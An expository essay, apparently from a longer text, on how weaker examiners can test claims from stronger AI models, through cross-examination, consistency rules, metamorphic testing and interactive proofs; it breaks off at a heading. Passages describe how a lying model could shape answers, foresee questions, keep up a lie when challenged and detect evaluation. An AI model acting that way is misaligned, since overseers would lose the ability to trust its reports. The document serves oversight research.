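# Cross-examining an AI model that knows more than its examiner

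## The problem of testing answers one cannot check

Cross-examining an AI model means testing one of its claims by asking it further questions and seeing whether the answers fit together. The method is for people who cannot look up the right answer. For example, someone asked on the history pages of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, what the first overland road from Sweden to Finland was, and nobody replied for at least two years. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unsolved questions of this sort and put them to language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the road ran around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia, crossed the Torne River near the town of Tornio, and developed from older tracks into a regular post road by the eighteenth century. It also mentioned the founding of Tornio in 1621 and the Swedish system of roadside inns. A historian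 might well write something like this, but a reader who is not a historian cannot tell whether it is right.

Nie and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3, reread each answer several times to look for errors. o3 rejected the answer about the road as too vague on the date, citing a regulation on inns from 1622 and a postal decree from 1636, which the non-historian cannot check either. The researchers meant these checks to rule out wrong answers, not to prove right ones, and many wrong answers still passed. People examined 91 of the 144 answers that passed and found 10 correct. There were few right answers to find because most of the questions were beyond the models of the time, but a reader who trusted the answers that passed would still have been wrong about nine times in ten.

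Cross-examination asks the model for more answers, whereas rereading uses only what it has already written. The examiner is the person or model that asks the questions and judges the answers, and the examinee is the model whose claim is under test. Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can check it. For example, some road was the first, even if no living person knows which. A set of answers has coherence if all of them could be true together. A contradiction is a set of answers that breaks a rule the correct answers would have to obey, so at least one of them is wrong. A pass is a cross-examination that ends without the examiner finding a contradiction or rejecting the claim. Examiners can miss contradictions, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the answers are coherent.

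### Cross-examination in three stages

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, adapted courtroom cross-examination for two language models, neither of which has a reference text to consult. In the setup stage, the examiner receives the claim and writes questions to test it, which the examinee receives one at a time. In the follow-up stage, the examiner reads the replies and states whether it has more questions. This repeats until it has none or the exchange reaches five turns. The examiner must then declare the claim correct or incorrect, and the researchers count any other response as a rejection. Examinations averaged six or seven questions.

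Their opening example is the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife is called, whether Hera has any association with marriage, and whether other gods do. The examinee now replied that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After one more question, about the role of Hymenaeus, the examiner ruled the original claim incorrect. It needed no Greek mythology for this, only the rule that a question with a single right answer should get the same answer twice. (One could quibble. The examinee did call Hera a goddess of marriage, so the verdict depends on reading "the god of marriage" as the title of one particular figure.)

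Across four sets of factual questions the method caught most of the false claims, but one that it missed is more instructive. The examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners. Under questioning it said that the shape has eight triangular faces, twelve edges and eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each vertex. The examiner accepted the claim. Some of the arithmetic does come out: eight triangles have 24 sides, two sides make one edge, and that gives twelve. Eight vertices with three edges each have 24 edge-ends, two to an edge, and that gives twelve again. But Euler's formula says that in any convex solid the vertices minus the edges plus the faces equal 2, and here

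8 − 12 + 8 = 4.

A real octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. So the contradiction was in the transcript, but an examiner who checked only the two edge counts would have been reassured.

Even if the examiner had known every relevant rule, it would still have been testing whether the answers agree with one another. True answers always agree, so disagreement proves that something is false, but false answers can also agree, so agreement doesn't prove that they are true. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of their examinations by hand and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered the examiner's questions falsely. They suggest that the model may have learned a set of wrong facts that are "mutually consistent", which would leave the examiner few contradictions to find. How strongly a pass supports a claim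 therefore depends on how much more likely true claims are to pass than false ones.

*LM vs LM* does not answer that question for an examinee that knows more than its examiner, because it never tested one. In two of its three pairings the same model played both roles, and in the third ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a weaker model.

### Plato's doctor

Plato argues in the *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) that such an examiner is bound to fail. Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance could be a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks what a person with only this knowledge could do with it.

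Socrates argues that people know health through medicine, harmony through music, and building through the builder's art. Someone who has none of these and knows only about knowledge as such could perhaps tell that another man knows something, but not what he knows. To test whether a man is a doctor, one has to test him on health and disease, the subject that distinguishes medicine from other sciences. That means taking actual cases and asking whether what he says about them is true and whether what he does is right. Nobody can pursue either question without medicine, so only a doctor can tell a man who knows the art from one who "pretends or thinks he does". Socrates concludes that one can recognise only "one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

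The argument depends mostly on the step from testing a doctor to checking that each thing he says is true. A layman can instead check whether the doctor contradicts himself. If the doctor tells a patient in the morning that a drug is safe for him and at noon that the same drug would kill him, the layman can tell that something is wrong without knowing which statement is right. Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, describes an art of examining that fits this more modest job, one that "has in view not the man who has knowledge, but the ignorant pretender". An examiner using it can work from whatever the answerer has already granted.

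Plato's argument applies to the other outcome, not to this use of questions. If the doctor answers everything smoothly, the layman has to decide how much that shows, and a well-read impostor would answer smoothly too. Outside some special problems where agreement can settle the matter, the layman can only compare how often real doctors and impostors get through the questioning, and Socrates gives him no reason to expect much of a difference.

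### Three kinds of capability gap

The capability gap is how much more capable the examinee is than the examiner. The gap can be in knowledge, reasoning or foresight, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In a knowledge gap, the examinee has facts that the examiner lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) created one on purpose in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They gave a strong model an article and asked a weaker model to judge a question about it without seeing the article. In the arrangement they call consultancy, the judge questions a single strong model that argues for one of two answers. This kind of gap is the easiest to close, because someone can give the judge the article. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives an example from the American courts. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether a defendant will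 reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess them if the owner disclosed them. The Swedish road is another example, since the right document would settle the question.

In a reasoning gap, the examiner has all the relevant material but cannot follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues studied this with questions in mathematics, logic and science where judge and consultant saw the same material. *UQ* contains a clearer example, a five-step proof that o3 wrote in answer to an open question in analysis. The fourth step assumed that any bounded continuous function can be approximated as closely as one likes, everywhere at once, by functions that are zero outside some limited region. The constant function 1 on the number line is a counterexample, because wherever the approximating function is zero, it is off by exactly 1. This counterexample takes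 one sentence to state, but a reader without the training could study the full proof for a week and not find it. More disclosure would not help, because nothing is missing from the proof the reader sees. Rost makes a similar point about the most capable AI systems, hypothesizing from his own ratings of six cases that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not give overseers what they need.

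A foresight gap means that the examinee can predict what the examiner will ask. The clearest evidence comes from research on human liars, who prepare for the questions they expect. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes an experiment by Sooniste and colleagues in which some participants planned something innocent, while others planned a mock crime and prepared a cover story. Interviewers asked both groups what they intended to do, which the liars had expected, and how they had planned it, which the liars mostly had not expected. The two groups described their intentions in equal detail, but the truth-tellers gave more detail about their planning. A model needs some foresight of this kind to behave differently under examination, and Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

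A real examiner is likely to face all three at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came close to that situation by using a strong model that had no secret information, only greater general ability. The researchers assigned Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 an answer to defend, true in some sessions and false in others, and told it to keep to one coherent line of argument. The questions covered subjects most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Non-experts questioned the model for three rounds and then chose between two answers. They had been right 51.25% of the time beforehand and were right 48.75% of the time afterwards. The model could defend either answer coherently, so hearing its defence did not help them choose. A trained examiner might do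 better, since these judges had no particular method for finding contradictions.

Kenton and colleagues tried a version in which the consultant chose which answer to argue for. The judges, all language models, found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their being convinced was no evidence that the answer was right.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

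Plato's phrase covers both the man who pretends to know medicine and the man who wrongly thinks he knows it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) makes the same distinction for models, defining a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. If developers train a model to say the sky is green, it is lying if it still believes otherwise, but making an honest mistake if it has come to believe the sky is green.

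An examinee that is honestly mistaken does nothing to protect its claim. It answers each new question as well as it can, and if the rest of its knowledge is sound, as with Hymenaeus, its answers may expose the mistake. It hardly matters whether the examinee can foresee the questions, because it wouldn't change its answers to protect the claim. An honest mistake can still go undetected if the examinee holds related mistaken beliefs that agree with it, or if the examiner doesn't think of the right check, such as Euler's formula.

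A lying model can shape every answer to suit its claim, and each kind of gap between it and the examiner makes this easier. It can invent details about things the examiner doesn't know, work out their consequences further than the examiner can follow, and prepare replies to the obvious questions. Unlike a human liar, a model in Cohen and colleagues' procedure doesn't have to remember what it said, because each new prompt includes its earlier answers.

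Those researchers did test false claims that models had produced on request, and the examiners rejected most of them. But the models had been told only to give a wrong answer, not to keep defending it under questioning. Cooney and colleagues gave their lie detectors a harder test by also telling the model, in half of their lie-inducing instructions, to keep up the lie when challenged.

In people, a consistent story is poor evidence of honesty. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, review studies in which groups of liars were often as consistent as groups telling the truth, and sometimes more so. The usual explanation is that liars repeat what they have prepared, while truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time and gain or lose details. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports that liars did contradict themselves more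 than truth-tellers when interviewers asked focused questions, pressed for quick replies and gave no warning of a second interview. It is unclear how far this applies to models, since a model answering a question about Swedish roads is not remembering a journey, but the part about preparation seems likely to apply.

Current tools cannot reliably tell an examiner whether a false answer is a lie or an honest mistake. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Three detectors that use a model's internal activity or its word probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. A fourth, which uses the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs show up there. An examiner who cannot rule out a lie should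 therefore trust a pass less than if the model were known to be honest.

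## Choosing rules that hold whatever the right answer is

Someone who knows neither of two answers may still know how they must be related. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. No team can win the tournament without getting past the group stage, so anyone can tell that at least one of these numbers is wrong, even with no opinion about Argentina. A consistency rule is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy, whatever they are. Euler's formula is one such rule for solids. An even simpler rule, that the same question should get the same answer, exposed the false claim about Hera.

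Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use the World Cup example and state the idea formally. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which perhaps nobody knows. A consistency rule has the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

P is a relation between the questions that a person can verify. Here it is that x₁ asks for the chance of winning and x₂ for the chance of getting past the group stage of the same tournament. Q is a relation between the answers, here y₁ ≤ y₂. Now put the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) in place of the true ones. If the model were right every time, its answers would be the true answers and would satisfy Q. So if they break Q, the model is wrong at least once. The examiner doesn't learn which answer is wrong. (A forecast of 50% isn't true or false in the way a date is, but no evidence could justify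 both of the numbers for Argentina.)

The argument fails if the rule has exceptions, so the examiner needs to be sure it has none. Wrong answers should also tend to break the rule, which is harder to ensure.

### Programs whose output nobody can check

Software testers had this problem long before language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. A tester can easily check that the route exists, but would have to find the shortest route again by some other means to check that no shorter one exists.

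Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which runs the same program on related inputs. In their example, the program reports that the shortest distance from point c to point a is 34, on a route that passes through b. The tester asks for the distance from a to c, which must also be 34. The tester can also ask for the distances from c to b and from b to a, which must add up to 34. Testers call these rules about how the answers must relate metamorphic relations.

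The researchers chose these rules to catch a bug that programs of this kind sometimes have, which is failing to update the distances to intermediate points. A program with that bug would probably make a different mistake when it started from the other end. The rules would miss some other bugs, since a program that doubled every distance would satisfy both. In a network with one-way streets, the addition rule still holds but the reversal rule doesn't, so a tester who used the reversal rule there would report bugs in a correct program.

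### Four rules for a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test a model that was already much better than people, and in 2023 few existed outside games. They chose Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. No human can say whether a score of 0.3 is correct, but anyone who knows how the pieces move can find pairs of positions that should get the same score.

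The forced-move rule applies when a player has only one legal move. Playing it can't change who is winning, so the score should stay the same, apart from a change of sign because the opponent is now to move. The recommended-move rule applies the same reasoning to the move Leela rates best, though the researchers allowed for a small drift because uncertainty shrinks as the game progresses. Position mirroring swaps White's and Black's setups, which should leave the player to move with the same prospects. The board-transformation rule covers positions without pawns or castling, where direction doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the score.

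The researchers tested the first three of these rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. They tested board transformations on 200,000 randomly generated positions, with the same four pieces for each side, because positions with many pieces and no pawns are rare in real play. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions in its tree of continuations) per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The table gives the share of cases in which two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

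| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

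Leela is consistent most of the time, but in 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180, rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than half the distance between a draw and a win. Board transformations probably look worst partly because the researchers tried seven rotations and reflections of each position and recorded the largest difference.

One of the failures came from a master game. Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move it put them at 0%, because the move let White checkmate. A beginner who could not have found the flaw in the rook move can still see that the two estimates are inconsistent.

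Stockfish, an engine of a different design, also broke all four rules when the researchers set it to play at Leela's strength.

### Random and targeted search

An examiner needs more questions to find each contradiction in a stronger examinee. When Fluri and colleagues increased Leela's search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, failures of the recommended-move rule fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold for counting a failure. Differences above 0.25 occurred in about one position in 9 when Leela did no real search, one in 500 at 400 nodes and one in 3,300 at 3,200 nodes. Failures fell more slowly than the number of nodes grew, but an examiner with a few dozen questions would need luck to find even one difference that large at 3,200 nodes.

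There is also evidence that a fixed set of rules can stop exposing inconsistencies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of Stockfish. The earlier study found that Stockfish, searching ten half-moves deep, broke every rule in the study's set on some of more than 40,000 positions. The later study reproduced those failures but found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper. For each position, there was a depth beyond which the rules no longer revealed any difference.

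An examiner can find more serious errors with a targeted search than by sampling at random. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then took the boards with the largest changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, made small random alterations, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting over. After 50,000 boards, 0.09% had a difference above 0.75, against 0.01% for random sampling, a reported ninefold gain. The targeted search found fewer small differences than random sampling did (8.9% against 15.0% above 0.05), so it can help an examiner find a few serious errors but not estimate how often the model errs.

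Access to the model's internals helps even more. In a test with a model that predicts violations of the European Convention on Human Rights, the researchers reworded one fact in each case. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the verdict, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily internally flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts.

### Forecasts, bail decisions and newer models

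Probability supplies rules for almost any subject. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions and checked four things. The chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. A quantity that can only rise, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, shouldn't fall in later years. And forecasts of two events A and B should satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A). GPT-4 broke the first three strongly in 11% to 16% of cases, compared with 31% to 53% for the older model. Bayes' rule hardly improved, with strong violations falling only from 69% to 59%. (The percentages are not comparable between rules. For Bayes' rule the researchers took the square root of the mismatch, so a mismatch of 0.04 already counted as strong.)

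They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then asked again after making each criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

These models are now very old. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. In one item, three invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees the sources' track records. Nothing in the item states whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is a careful source or a careless one, so the model has to infer it. The model states, in separate conversations, the chance that the plant closes, the chance that the Gazette is careful, and the chance that the plant closes in each case. The correct figures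 fit together like this:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

In this sum, 0.258 is the chance that the Gazette is careful, and 0.114 is the chance that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful. The chance that the Gazette is careless is 0.742, and the plant's chance of closing is then 0.374. An examiner can do this sum with the model's own numbers, without knowing the correct ones.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. All seven models nearly always satisfied the easiest rule, that the chances of all the possibilities add up to 1. But Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed by a lot on items that described the sources only in words and asked about a chain of linked claims. Haiku's average gap was equivalent to the difference between 50% and about 69%.

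Potash also separated real inconsistency from noise by asking the same questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap overall. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. More of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. An examiner who sees a mismatch between two probabilities should therefore reword the questions and ask again before concluding much from it.

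A model that gets better at following one rule may not get better at following another. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the adding-up rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the reverse pattern in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after training in forecasting. On one measure, its violations fell by 33% for rewordings and by 75% for the rule about two events both happening, but rose by 46% for an event and its opposite. A model tuned on the usual rules may still fail an unusual one, so examiners have a reason to keep some rules secret.

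An examiner can test a model's probabilities without choosing rules one at a time. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election and the model gives each a 50% chance. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three add up to 150%. If the model bet on its forecasts, it would pay 50 cents for a ticket on each candidate that returns a dollar if that candidate wins, so it would lose 50 cents whoever won. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models with a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a loss in this way. A computer can search for such a combination, and if there is none, the answers don't violate any rule of probability. The examiner still has to know which events exclude or imply one another. The paper also stresses that coherent beliefs can be terrible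 ones. For example, a model that gave the winning candidate a 1% chance and split the rest between the other two would pass the test.

### Rules taken from the examinee's own explanation

An examiner who knows nothing useful about a subject can still check the model's answers against its earlier ones, much as Aristotle's examiner works from what the answerer has granted. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, built a program that does this. It takes a question and the model's answer and explanation, then writes yes-or-no follow-up questions and the replies a consistent model would give.

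The program breaks the text into short statements of the form subject, predicate, object. It separates the question's statements from the explanation's, then looks for a "path" or a "branch" between them. In a path, the object of a statement from the question is the subject of one from the explanation. In a branch, a statement from each source is about the same person. If the program finds neither, it uses a single statement from the explanation or, failing that, from the question. A language model then turns the statements into a question.

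In the researchers' example, one guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and another is handing out flyers about a cause. The question is who is giving. The guests belong to different religions because the example comes from a set designed to reveal social bias. The model's explanation was that the donor was giving items and the other guest was giving information, and its final answer was the guest with the flyers. The program used the path pattern to generate a question about whether donating items implied giving them, with yes as the expected answer. It used the explanation alone to generate the question "Is donating items giving?", with no as the expected answer, in line with the model's final answer.

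Those two expectations contradict each other, so the explanation had gone wrong before anyone asked a follow-up question. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't detect an explanation that doesn't match its own conclusion. An examiner using this method should check for such a mismatch first.

Eight annotators judged whether each question could expose a contradiction and whether its expected reply was right. The best version of the program got full marks for 18 of its 40 questions (45.0%), against 23 of 60 (38.3%) for the best method that left everything to a language model. These questions came from only 20 explanations, so the difference could easily be chance. When the program failed, it more often produced no question, which made bad questions easier to avoid. The annotators rated only the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors such questions would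 catch.

A broken rule also means less here than in chess. If the model's explanation contradicts its reply to the follow-up, at least one is wrong, but the error might be in the explanation, and the original claim might still be true. The model could also have given a correct answer for a bad reason.

### Strict rules and loose ones

Most of the rules in the chess study hold without exception, so every serious violation of them is a real error. Fluri and colleagues preferred such rules and accepted that they would miss many errors. They suggest that as models improve and contradictions get rarer, examiners may have to use rules that only usually hold and have people check each violation.

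Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give an idea of how much work this would take. They collected 191 rules for language tasks from 44 earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4 and two open models in about 560,000 tests. A typical test altered a text slightly and checked whether the model's answer changed or stayed the same, as the rule required. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests. The researchers then read nearly a thousand of the violations and judged that 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing program, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

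Cho and colleagues explain the false alarms by comparing language with arithmetic. The rule that x² = (−x)² leaves nothing to interpret. The rule that a spelling mistake shouldn't change the answer is less reliable. In a question about Chile, their program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which a model could reasonably fail to recognise. Replacing a word with a synonym is usually harmless, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may make the review more positive. Repeating the failed tests didn't separate real faults from false alarms, since 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs.

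Rules about chess positions can be loose too. Hu and colleagues asked six language models from 2025 to score positions before and after a half-turn of the board. No model scored more than 10.6% of the pairs within three pawns of each other. Often the model had misread the rotated position, and 818 times the outputs wrongly stated that a side had more than one king. But in 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one didn't, so the two were only roughly equivalent. The researchers therefore kept only pairs that Stockfish scored about equally, which works because Stockfish plays far better chess than the language models do. An examiner of the strongest model in a field has no better judge to consult on whether a loose rule holds in a particular case.

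Strictness alone doesn't make a rule useful, since some strict rules are very easy to satisfy. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure this as the informativeness of a rule,

I = −log₂(share of possible answer combinations that satisfy the rule).

Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers. The rule "If Argentina wins, it gets past the group stage" excludes only one of the four, so its informativeness is −log₂(3/4), or about 0.4 bits. A rule that two rewordings must get the same answer excludes two of the four, so it has an informativeness of 1 bit. Ten separate rules of that kind would total 10 bits, and a model that answered by tossing coins would satisfy all of them about once in a thousand tries.

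A mistaken model doesn't answer at random, though. If it has learned a wrong date, it will give the same date however the question is phrased, so ten rewordings may be no harder for it to pass than one. Cho and colleagues tested such rules on questions with known answers. In question answering, the models passed about 88% of the tests whether their original answer was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio of a pass, meaning the chance that a true claim passes divided by the chance that a false one does, was therefore about 1, so a pass on one of these tests was no evidence that the original answer was true. The automatic comparison of answers was crude, which makes the result less clear. Even so, it is better to ask about other facts that the claim would affect, as the octahedron's faces and edges constrain its corners, before trying rewordings.

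### Subjects with few useful rules

The most revealing rules tend to require the most knowledge. Anyone can reword a question or quote a model's explanation back to it. But the probability rules require knowing how events are related, the chess rules require knowing how the pieces move, and Euler's formula requires some geometry. Chen and colleagues needed to know where route-finding programs usually go wrong. According to *GenMorph* (2023), such rules exist in virtually any non-trivial software, but finding them automatically is difficult. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that testers choose them by hand and need a deep understanding of both the program and its subject. An examiner who knows much less than the model may therefore know that good rules exist without being able to name one.

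A rule also needs questions with definite answers. One of the tasks in the study by Cho and colleagues was to name the relation between two people or things in a text. For Charles I and Charles II, both "son" and "successor" are correct. If a model says "son" the first time and "successor" after a small change to the text, it breaks the rule that the answer should stay the same, though it has made no mistake. Answers broke the rules in 32% of the tests on this task, a higher rate than on any other. Cho and colleagues attribute this largely to questions with several right answers. An examiner could accept any answer compatible with the original one, but deciding whether "successor" is compatible with "son" takes some knowledge of English kings, and a looser standard would miss more errors.

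The question about the first overland road from Sweden to Finland is harder still. A non-historian can state a few strict rules, such as that nobody can have travelled the road before it existed and that each stage of the route has to begin where the last one ended. But Gemini answered that older tracks developed into a regular post road by the eighteenth century, and it gave no date for the road's beginning. If the model later mentioned a traveller in 1590, it could say that he had used one of the older tracks. The examiner could press for a date and a definition of "road", then check later answers against both. But a model with a coherent but mistaken history of the region could still easily keep its dates in order, and probably only a historian of Scandinavian roads would think of the rule that would expose the mistake.

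## Problems in which consistency can certify an answer

For some problems, an examiner who could never find the answer can question a far stronger examinee and become almost certain that its claim is true. Computer scientists call this procedure an interactive proof. Arora and Barak introduce it in *Computational Complexity* (2007) with a taste test. Marla claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur chooses at random which drink to pour into each of two cups. Marla then tastes both and names them. They do this 50 times. If Marla is only guessing, her chance of getting every round right is about one in a million billion. Arthur can check her answers without being able to taste the difference himself, because he poured the drinks.

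### Telling two graphs apart

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), apply the same idea to a mathematical claim. A graph here is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. It is easy to convince someone that two graphs are isomorphic by showing them the renumbering, but harder to convince them that two graphs are not. Graphs with 50 points have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renumberings, too many to check one by one.

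Suppose the examinee claims that graphs A and B are different. The examiner secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the examinee, which has to name the original. If A and B really are different, the scrambled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough examinee can always tell which. If they are the same, any scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from A or from B. It carries no information about the coin toss, so the examinee can only guess. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is

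(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

A capable examinee always passes if its claim is true, so a pass is about a million times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Being cleverer doesn't help an examinee with a false claim, because the scrambled graph then contains no information about which graph it came from.

The examiner can do this because it knows the answer to its own question. When Cohen and colleagues' examiner asked about Hera, it could only compare one reply with another. Here, the examiner compares each reply with the result of its own coin toss, which the examinee can reliably work out only if its claim is true. A wrong reply shows less than a long run of right ones, because either the graphs are the same or the examinee isn't good enough to tell them apart.

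Two conditions define an interactive proof. Completeness means that some examinee can get a true claim accepted with high probability. Soundness means that no examinee, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted except with low probability. If these probabilities are at least c and at most s, a capable examinee is at least c/s times as likely to pass when the claim is true as when it is false. Arora and Barak require only c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, a ratio of 2, because an examiner can make the chance of error as low as needed by repeating the procedure with new coin tosses, a guarantee that rewording a factual question does not give.

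The coin tosses are essential. Arora and Barak show that if the examiner's questions follow a fixed rule, asking them achieves no more than reading a written proof, since the examinee could write out the whole exchange beforehand. In the graph game the toss must also stay secret, because an examinee that saw it would pass every time. But Goldwasser and Sipser proved that examiners can replace any game of this kind with one where they toss coins openly.

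For graphs, the open version relies on counting. If A and B have n points and no symmetries, renumbering them produces 2 × n! distinct graphs when A and B are different, and n! when they are the same up to renumbering. The examiner announces a random rule that sorts graphs into boxes, picks a box, and asks for a renumbered copy of A or B that belongs in it. The examinee sees the whole question but couldn't have predicted it. Such a copy is more likely to exist if A and B are different, because there are twice as many graphs to choose from.

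### Questions that turn one lie into another

The graph game is a special case of a much more general result, IP = PSPACE, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir established in 1990. It means that two sets of problems are identical. IP is the set of problems in which an examiner who has limited time and can flip coins can check an answer by questioning one examinee with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length.

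The proof uses the sumcheck protocol, which resembles an ordinary cross-examination. Take the formula g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2. The four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 give 2, 2, 3 and 6, which add to 13. Suppose the examinee claims that the total is 15.

The examiner asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), written as a formula in x. The honest reply is 5x + 4, but its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 9, which add up to 13 and would expose the false claim. So the examinee answers 5x + 5, whose values add up to the claimed 15. The examiner picks a random number, say 7. The examinee's formula implies that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 40, but the true sum is 39. The examiner then asks for g(7, y). The honest reply, 21y + 9, would give 39, so the examinee answers 20y + 10, which gives 40. The examiner picks another random number, say 4, and the examinee's formula implies that g(7, 4) is 90. The examiner puts 7 and 4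 into the original formula and gets 93.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, call the checks along the way "Consistency Tests" and the last calculation the "Final Test". The consistency tests didn't catch this lie, because the examinee's answers agreed with one another, but they forced the examinee to replace a false claim about a large sum with a false claim about a single number, which the examiner could calculate. The examinee escapes detection only if the examiner picks a number at which the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the examiner picks at random from a million numbers, the chance is at most one in a million per round.

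With two variables, the examiner could just add up the values directly. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ values to add, but the questioning takes only 100 rounds and one calculation at the end. If the formula is as simple in each variable as this one, the probability that the examiner will accept a false total is at most 1 in 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the examiner has an exact description of the problem and makes no mistakes in its calculations. The honest examinee may also need more computing power to prove an answer than to find it. To show that a logical formula has no solution, for example, the examinee in this protocol has to calculate sums with exponentially many terms.

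Babai and colleagues proved a companion result for several examinees, MIP = NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose shortest known proofs are exponentially long, and an examiner with limited time can check answers to them by questioning two examinees that can agree on a story beforehand but can't communicate during questioning. The examiner asks one examinee all its questions, then asks the other just one of them, chosen at random. The second examinee doesn't know what else the first was asked, so the first can't safely tailor each answer to the questions that came before it. With 100 questions, one check may catch a cheating pair only 1% of the time, but the pair would pass 1,000 checks in a row less than once in 20,000 attempts. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) traces the idea to the questioning of suspects who are trying to cover up a crime.

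### Checking a program against itself

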